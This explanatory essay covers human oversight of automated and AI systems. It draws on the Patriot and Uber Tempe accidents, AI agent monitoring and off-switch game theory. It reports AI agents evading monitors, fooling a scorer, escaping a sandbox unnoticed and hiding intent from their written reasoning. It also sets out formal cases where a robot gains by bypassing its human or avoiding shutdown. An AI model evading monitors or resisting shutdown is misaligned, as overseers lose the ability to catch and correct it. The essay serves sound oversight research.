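Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias, so telling the storage administrator to pay attention probably won't be enough. The monitor is also an automated system, and an administrator who trusts it may stop looking for trouble whenever it raises no alert.

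More recent evidence suggests that knowing about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's suggestions while diagnosing written cases. Doctors given correct suggestions scored about 85% on average, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

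People seem to supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have learned when to step in rather than simply become complacent. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and the paper didn't measure how often people catch an agent that does something harmful once in 10,000 actions.

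A deployer can measure how often reviewers miss problems by adding staged cases to their queue. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The inserted images show how many threats screeners miss, and they also help screeners stay alert by making threats appear more often.

Reviewers can also misjudge a real alarm. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue despite a security alert. Using a model as the reviewer avoids the problem of boredom, but the model can still make misjudgements, as the investigators of that attack found.

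### What an agent can do in an hour

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, partly to extend monitoring to more of its systems. The monitoring system the company described that month uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI aims for it to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If nobody clears the alert within another 30 minutes, the work pauses.

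A company with a fixed amount of compute would use about a sixth of it to monitor every action. Checking a random quarter of actions would reduce this to about 5%, but the company would then miss at least three-quarters of harmful actions that happen only once.

An AI agent can also do a lot in an hour. If it acts every ten seconds, it can take 180 actions before the alert and 360 before the pause. A group of 700 agents, about as many as took part in the attack on Hugging Face, could take 252,000 actions in that hour. A single agent copying data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move 450 gigabytes.

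How much an hour's delay matters depends on whether people can undo the damage. If the storage agent can only move files to a holding folder, the administrator can restore everything it moved during that hour, but if it can delete backups permanently, the administrator can only learn from the alert why they are gone. The drone could attack its operator and finish its mission before the first alert. Still, an alert within an hour would have been a big improvement in July, when the attack on Hugging Face ran for most of a day and the agents had been passing messages for about ten weeks.

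People may take longer to respond than the monitor. Rein links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. At one action every ten seconds, the agent could have taken about 1,000 actions in that time. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, the run would have paused within about 45 minutes unless someone cleared the alert.

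An automatic pause limits the damage from a slow review, but it also puts pressure on the reviewers. Suppose the agent in the arithmetic above takes its 100,000 actions in a day. The monitor then raises an alarm every 86 seconds, and if each takes five minutes to review, the deployer needs four reviewers on duty at all times. With three, a backlog builds, and within about three hours some alerts will go uncleared for more than 30 minutes. From then on the system will regularly pause work, and more than 99% of the flagged actions will be harmless. This gives reviewers a strong reason to clear alerts quickly without reading them properly.

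A monitor can prevent an action only if it finishes its check before the action takes effect. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats these blocking measures separately from background monitoring. Blocking slows the agent down. If an agent takes 360 actions in an hour, a three-second check on each one would add 18 minutes. A deployer can reduce the delay by blocking only actions that are hard to undo, such as permanent deletions, and checking the rest afterwards, but it has to know in advance which actions those are. If a person has to make the decision, they may also take too long.

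### What written reasoning adds

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can sometimes catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Language models produce text piece by piece, and everything they have written becomes part of the input for what comes next, so they can use the text as scratch paper. If a problem needs more steps than the model can manage internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them.

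The agent's reasoning can also reveal a purpose that its actions don't. A notice sent at 3 a.m. looks innocent unless the monitor can also read that the agent planned to wait until the administrator was asleep. Schneider's result still applies, because the text is only part of one run and doesn't prove what the agent would have done otherwise, but it gives the monitor much better evidence than the actions alone.

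A model's written reasoning may be incomplete evidence of how it reached its answer, because training usually rewards a good answer, not an accurate account of the process. The model may leave out something that influenced its choice, or write a justification that had no influence. It may also learn to hide its intent if trainers penalise what they find in the reasoning, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. As models become able to do more reasoning internally, they also need to write less of it down.

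AISI has measured some of these changes in models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports several of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take the student about six minutes.

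Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Another AISI experiment tested a monitor that could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. The model had to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the results reflect the model's ability more than what customers should expect. The monitor caught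 nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions, as we would expect if each extra step gives it another chance to detect the escape.

A model that can solve a maths problem silently can't necessarily plan a long attack silently. Rein considers current AI systems relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. The July agents, for example, wrote at length about the scorer they were trying to fool. The AISI results are a reason to doubt that this will last. A monitor that depends on written reasoning may also give no warning when it starts to miss things, because its output is the same for a missed plan as for a harmless run.

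### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to monitor what a model doesn't write down. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These carry the information the model is using, but nobody can read them directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates them into ordinary text. It consists of two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

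activation → written description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original activation as closely as possible. A description that omits something important makes this harder, so the descriptions should become more informative with training. By the researchers' measures, they did in all three Claude models tested.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle learn to use a phrase in a way that helps with the rebuilding but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it.

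Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has reorganised its work around this kind of use. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is the trend that AISI measured. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

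Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already built on tools that translate internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The experiment by Donnelly and colleagues supports this caution, since their tools couldn't reliably detect when a model had recognised a test without saying so. These monitors also have the same problem with false alarms as any other. For now, they are more useful as a second source of evidence about a case that something else has already flagged.

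### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

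They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check this judgment without seeing the examples.

A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe even if nobody monitors it well. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring may get harder at the same time. In its own report, Anthropic says it is very unlikely that a model has severe, widespread misalignment that remains undiscovered. If a model did, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

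METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

A more direct check may follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

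## When can a human override work in time?

An alarm only starts an override. The overseer still has to notice the alarm, understand what is wrong, decide whether to step in, and act, and the command then has to take effect. The override works only if

notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time until the harm

Suppose a car is driving itself at 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second), its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, and the person in the driver's seat needs 2.5 seconds to take over. The table shows one plausible way to divide those 2.5 seconds.

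| Step | Time | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the obstacle | 0.7 s | 12 m |
| Understand that the car isn't going to avoid it | 0.8 s | 13 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.4 s | 7 m |
| Move a foot to the pedal and press it | 0.6 s | 10 m |
| Brake to a stop | 2.4 s | 20 m |
| Total | 4.9 s | 62 m |

At 60 km/h, the car covers about 42 metres during the takeover, twice the distance it needs for braking. At 120 km/h, the takeover distance doubles to 83 metres and the braking distance quadruples to 79. These figures assume an average takeover time, but a driver may sometimes need six seconds, in which case the car travels 100 metres before braking begins, even at 60 km/h.

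Slower systems have the same problem on a longer timescale. If the storage agent sends its one-hour notice at 3 a.m. and the administrator wakes at 8, the veto comes four hours late even if the administrator responds immediately on waking.

### Waiting for a yes or for a no

Under an approval rule, the system waits as long as the person needs to decide, whereas under a veto rule the person must object before the system stops waiting and acts.

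A veto rule can be slower than an approval rule. If an administrator gets an hour's notice to veto each deletion, every deletion takes at least an hour, whereas under an approval rule the administrator could release an obviously harmless one in seconds. A shorter notice period makes the veto rule faster but leaves less time for a careful check.

A veto rule requires as much checking as an approval rule. If the agent proposes 200 deletions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 6 hours and 40 minutes under either rule. An administrator with four hours to spare can check 120. Under a veto rule the other 80 files are deleted unchecked, whereas under an approval rule they wait in a queue that everyone can see. The queue may tempt the administrator to approve deletions unread, but the deployer can at least see that the arrangement is failing.

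| | Approval rule | Veto rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Each action waits until someone answers | Each action waits for the full notice period, if there is one |
| Workload | The overseer has to check every action, and unchecked ones pile up | The overseer ought to check every action, but unchecked ones go ahead |
| Lost link | The system takes no action | The system takes every action |

The last row should usually decide which rule to use. An approval rule makes sense for deleting backups because doing nothing is safe, but doing nothing about an incoming missile may kill the people the system protects. One system can use both rules. For example, a car can brake without asking but wait for permission before crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The two rules also give a score-maximising system different reasons to interfere with its overseer, as the drone arithmetic showed.

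### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

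The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported after its investigation that the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The system classified one of the two jets as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

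The fault lay in the rules for classifying targets, which were a stand-in for the real aim of hitting only enemy missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's own inquiry into the loss of its Tornado jet found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. A jet descending towards its base could meet them.

The Patriots' operating method was also a poor fit for this war. The Defense Science Board described it as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. A crew would need that under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots fired on two of those flights, which is about 1 in 20,000 sorties but, on these figures, two of the eleven targets they fired at.

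The crews were the last check on a wrong classification. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. A minute is far longer than any driver gets, but the crews lacked independent information to use in that time. The electronic system for telling friend from foe, which sends an aircraft a coded challenge and checks for the right reply, performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery could also be "very much alone" because its links to other radars and headquarters were weak.

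In terms of the five steps, the crews noticed the target and could act in time, but they had little chance of understanding what it was. A more alert person looking at the same display would probably have made the same decision.

The investigators recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. They also wanted better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors may be more dependable, since they reduce how often a crew has to tell a jet from a missile. More operator control is a drawback when several missiles arrive together and a minute spent on each is too long, which is the situation the automatic method was built for.

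### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

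| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
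| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Two design choices wasted most of the available time. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had consistently tracked that person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

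The third choice was to delay hard or sudden braking. If avoiding a crash needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up too suddenly, the system did nothing for one second. During that second, it could check whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over. It then braked up to its limit if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed down gently.

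Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the report doesn't attribute these collisions to sudden braking. But the rule was badly misspecified, because it took account of the harm from a needless emergency stop and gave no weight to the benefit of slowing down before hitting someone.

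The second in which the system suppressed braking is the best-known detail of the crash, but the time lost before that probably mattered more. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because the system limited how fast braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. If the system had recognised her 5.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped.

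Uber expected the operator to make up for all this. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet. Instead she was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, which would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

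The final alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds, too little for anyone to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, though she may not have been hurrying because that wasn't an emergency.

Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then switched to a single operator, which let it run more cars.

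### The hardest part of the job, with the least practice

Both accidents fit an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it. They then leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, and with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

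Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines the person in several ways. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner by the time they have to take over. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. An operator who steps in suddenly must also work out the plant's current state, which someone running it by hand would already know. If the computer makes decisions faster or better than a person could, the person can't properly check them in real time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

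The 2.5 seconds in the car example isn't fixed. Automation tends to lengthen it, and better automation may lengthen it more. The NTSB cites research finding that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times.

Fading skill doesn't explain the Tempe crash, though. The operator could drive, and ordinary drivers brake for pedestrians all the time, but she wasn't paying attention. The Patriot crews are a better example of Bainbridge's point about checking, because their training encouraged them to trust the software and gave them little practice at spotting its mistakes.

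### Training, shorter shifts and better displays

The usual reply is that deployers can prepare people better. Bainbridge herself suggested regular periods of manual control and simulator practice, but warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

Training helps most with the later steps, where the person has to know what to do. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, including on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped out like jaywalking pedestrians. The Tempe operator had finished this training and had later won an award for her performance. The training had prepared her for this hazard, but she could use it only if she was watching the road.

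Rotating operators is meant to help them notice problems by keeping each spell of watching short. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. That limit would have made no difference in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had also been looking at her phone since the trip began. A second person in the car seems a better remedy for that, and Uber went back to putting two people in each car.

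Displays can shorten the time an operator takes to notice and understand a problem. Uber also installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This addresses the actual failure, the operator's inattention, before there is an emergency. By contrast, a warning about the obstacle may come too late. Volvo's standard collision warning, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulations. The car would have been about 49 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop, leaving the driver about 1.4 seconds to react. A driver who took three seconds, as the operator had earlier in the trip, would still have hit her.

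### Fallback controllers

If people can't finish the steps in time, a machine can do some of them. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over when the system nears a limit. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control laws from the older 747. The aircraft was meant to stay within the range of conditions the backup could handle.

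The proof behind such a design is easiest to follow for braking. A small program checks the car every *T* seconds and lets the main controller keep driving only if

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

Here *d* is the distance to a stationary obstacle, *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its maximum acceleration and *b* is its braking deceleration. The first two terms are the distance the car would cover before the next check if the main controller accelerated as hard as it could. The last term is the distance the car would then need to stop. If the condition fails, the program brakes immediately. The previous check ensured there was enough room to stop, so a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle.

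At 60 km/h, with ten checks a second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 7 m/s², the program has to step in about 22 metres from the obstacle, compared with 62 metres for the human in the first example.

This guarantee holds whatever the main controller's objective is, even if that objective is misspecified or is to hit the obstacle. No one can currently prove anything nearly as strong about the controller itself. The guarantee does assume that the sensors report the obstacle correctly, the road gives enough grip, the obstacle stays where it is, and the main controller cannot alter the fallback or its inputs.

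In Tempe, a fallback that relied on the driving system's own classifications would have repeated its errors. Volvo's automatic emergency braking used separate sensors, but Uber had switched it off in self-driving mode because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and were run by the car's manufacturer, but in an independent track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

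Fallbacks can also produce false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. A fallback that brakes early will sometimes stop a car for a plastic bag, and the deployer will be tempted to weaken it. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph.

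A fallback also needs a limit it can measure and a safe state to move to. The storage agent could have a fallback that blocks any deletion of a file's last remaining copy, but not one that blocks misleading notices, for the reasons Schneider gave about what a monitor can enforce. The Patriot crews had no safe state, because holding fire could also kill people.

### What the law asks for

The EU and the US both have rules on human control, and neither sets a time for any of the five steps.

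As of December 2026, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't yet bind anyone. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, attributes the change to missing technical standards. Without those standards, companies couldn't be sure how to show that they complied.

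The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for rigorous testing under realistic conditions. It doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed platforms.

The directive's categories resemble the approval and veto rules. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these categories to the academic terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Semi-autonomous weapons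 fit the approval rule only loosely, because they include homing missiles that an operator fires and then leaves alone. The operator gives approval before launch and may have no way to withdraw it if a school bus arrives.

| Step | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies | The system gives feedback on its status |
| Understand | Overseers know its limits, can interpret its output and are aware of automation bias | Trained operators can readily understand the interface |
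| Decide | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output | Operators exercise "appropriate" judgment |
| Act | A stop button or something similar | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Take effect | The system halts in a safe state | Operators can stop a supervised weapon before damage becomes unacceptable |

The directive comes closer to a time limit. Its definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which expresses in words the inequality at the start of this section. But it does not specify who measures the operators' response, or how. It also exempts some supervised weapons from its senior-level review, including those that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, when operators have the least time.

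Uber's test car would have done well on the requirements in the Article 14 column. The operator could disengage the system instantly by braking, steering or pushing a red knob, and her training had covered its limitations. (The comparison is only illustrative, because the Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules and excludes military systems.) A strict regulator could still object, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late for that. Much will depend on whether the coming technical standards define "effectively" by measured response times.

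President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no revised text appears to be public. In a letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit operators' judgment. A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, since it also allows for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

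A bill that a Senate committee has approved would make some of the steps more concrete. It would require weapons to have adequate monitoring data for their controllers, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Patriot crews' trouble was understanding, so better data would have helped them, but manual control alone would not have.

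### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. He found that the evidence suggests people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also found that requiring oversight on the assumption that it works makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm.

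Although Green wrote about government decisions, which rarely have to be made in seconds, his argument fits the Tempe crash well. Holding back the brakes would have been very hard to defend in a car with nobody in it, but it seemed acceptable because an operator could brake. Responsibility then shifted to the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

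If everything else about the car stays the same, a weak check is better than none, and an attentive operator would probably have saved the woman's life. But Green worries that designers and officials accept a riskier system when they believe a person will catch its mistakes.

He would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that people can perform the planned oversight, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the system. For an override, the evidence would be measurements of how long ordinary operators on ordinary shifts take to override the system when they don't know when the fault is coming.

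Uber already had some of this evidence. Cameras in its cars pointed at the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it checked infrequently and usually after a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

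## What can an off switch guarantee?

An off switch is guaranteed to stop a system only if somebody presses it, the system hasn't interfered with it, and the command reaches everything the system has started. The system also has to stop in a safe state, or pressing the switch replaces one kind of harm with another. Most of the theory is about interference, because that is the problem a designer might hope to settle with a proof.

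### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once without giving the human a chance to intervene, for instance after disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

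The robot's objective is to get whatever the human values, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its three options are then worth

act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

wait for a human who always chooses correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human blocks the action whenever it would be harmful. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

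The drone in Hamilton's story has no such reason to wait, because its score for each site is fixed. To the drone, a veto is like a lightning strike that happens to stop the attack, a comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use. If a coin toss decided whether to switch off the robot in the example, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better by acting.

### A human who makes mistakes

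Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the human errs more than 40% of the time, the expected value of waiting falls below 2 and the robot does better by acting. Few overseers err that often, but the error rate the robot can tolerate falls as it becomes more confident. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, waiting is best only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be.

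| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the human ever makes a mistake. This is a problem because learning usually reduces uncertainty. A robot that has watched its owner for years may be 99% sure of what she wants, and her error rate must then be below 1% for the switch to be safe.

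Higher stakes help. If the 1% case would cost 100 points instead of 10, the robot should wait unless the human errs more than about 9% of the time. People also tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable the human is. With β at 5, the human mistakenly allows an action that costs 10 points about 12% of the time, and one that costs a single point about 45% of the time.

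If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's answer responds to the action's true value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's information. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often, but at random. When Δ is negative, the robot bypasses the human if it expects the action to be good and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad.

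A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But in this model the robot estimates the human's reliability itself, so if it wrongly rates a competent administrator as no more reliable than a toddler, it will bypass the administrator too.

The game's main results also depend on the robot losing nothing by asking the human, according to earlier work by Freedman and Gleave discussed in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). In the 60% example, even a perfect human is worth consulting only if the robot loses less than 4 points by asking. It might lose more than that if it has to wait five hours for an administrator to wake up.

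### Wrong beliefs from the start

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a programming error in the robot's initial beliefs can remove its reason to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and orders the robot to stop. By Bayes' rule, the robot should now believe that the action is good with probability

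P(good | stop) = P(good) × 0.05 / [P(good) × 0.05 + P(bad) × 0.95]

If the robot started at 60%, the probability falls to about 7%, and the robot should stop. If a programmer's mistake started it at 99.9%, the probability falls only to about 98%. The robot then treats the order as one of the human's rare errors and still expects 9.6 points from carrying on. If the programmer left out the harmful possibility altogether, the robot would carry on no matter how many times it was ordered to stop.

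The off switch was supposed to protect people from a badly specified objective, but here it works only if someone has specified the robot's beliefs well, which is a serious weakness. Inverse reward design has a similar limit because it also depends on the designer's assumptions.

Carey argues for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on a whole set of beliefs being right. Nayebi's proposal to rank deference above the task partly achieves this, though the system still has to learn accurately what counts as deference.

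### When each side has information the other lacks

The original game also assumes that the human has all the information the robot has. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may do best to avoid being switched off, even if the human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goal.

In one example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she can see which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

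| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average over the four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does best if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, which leaves the human out of half the decisions. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

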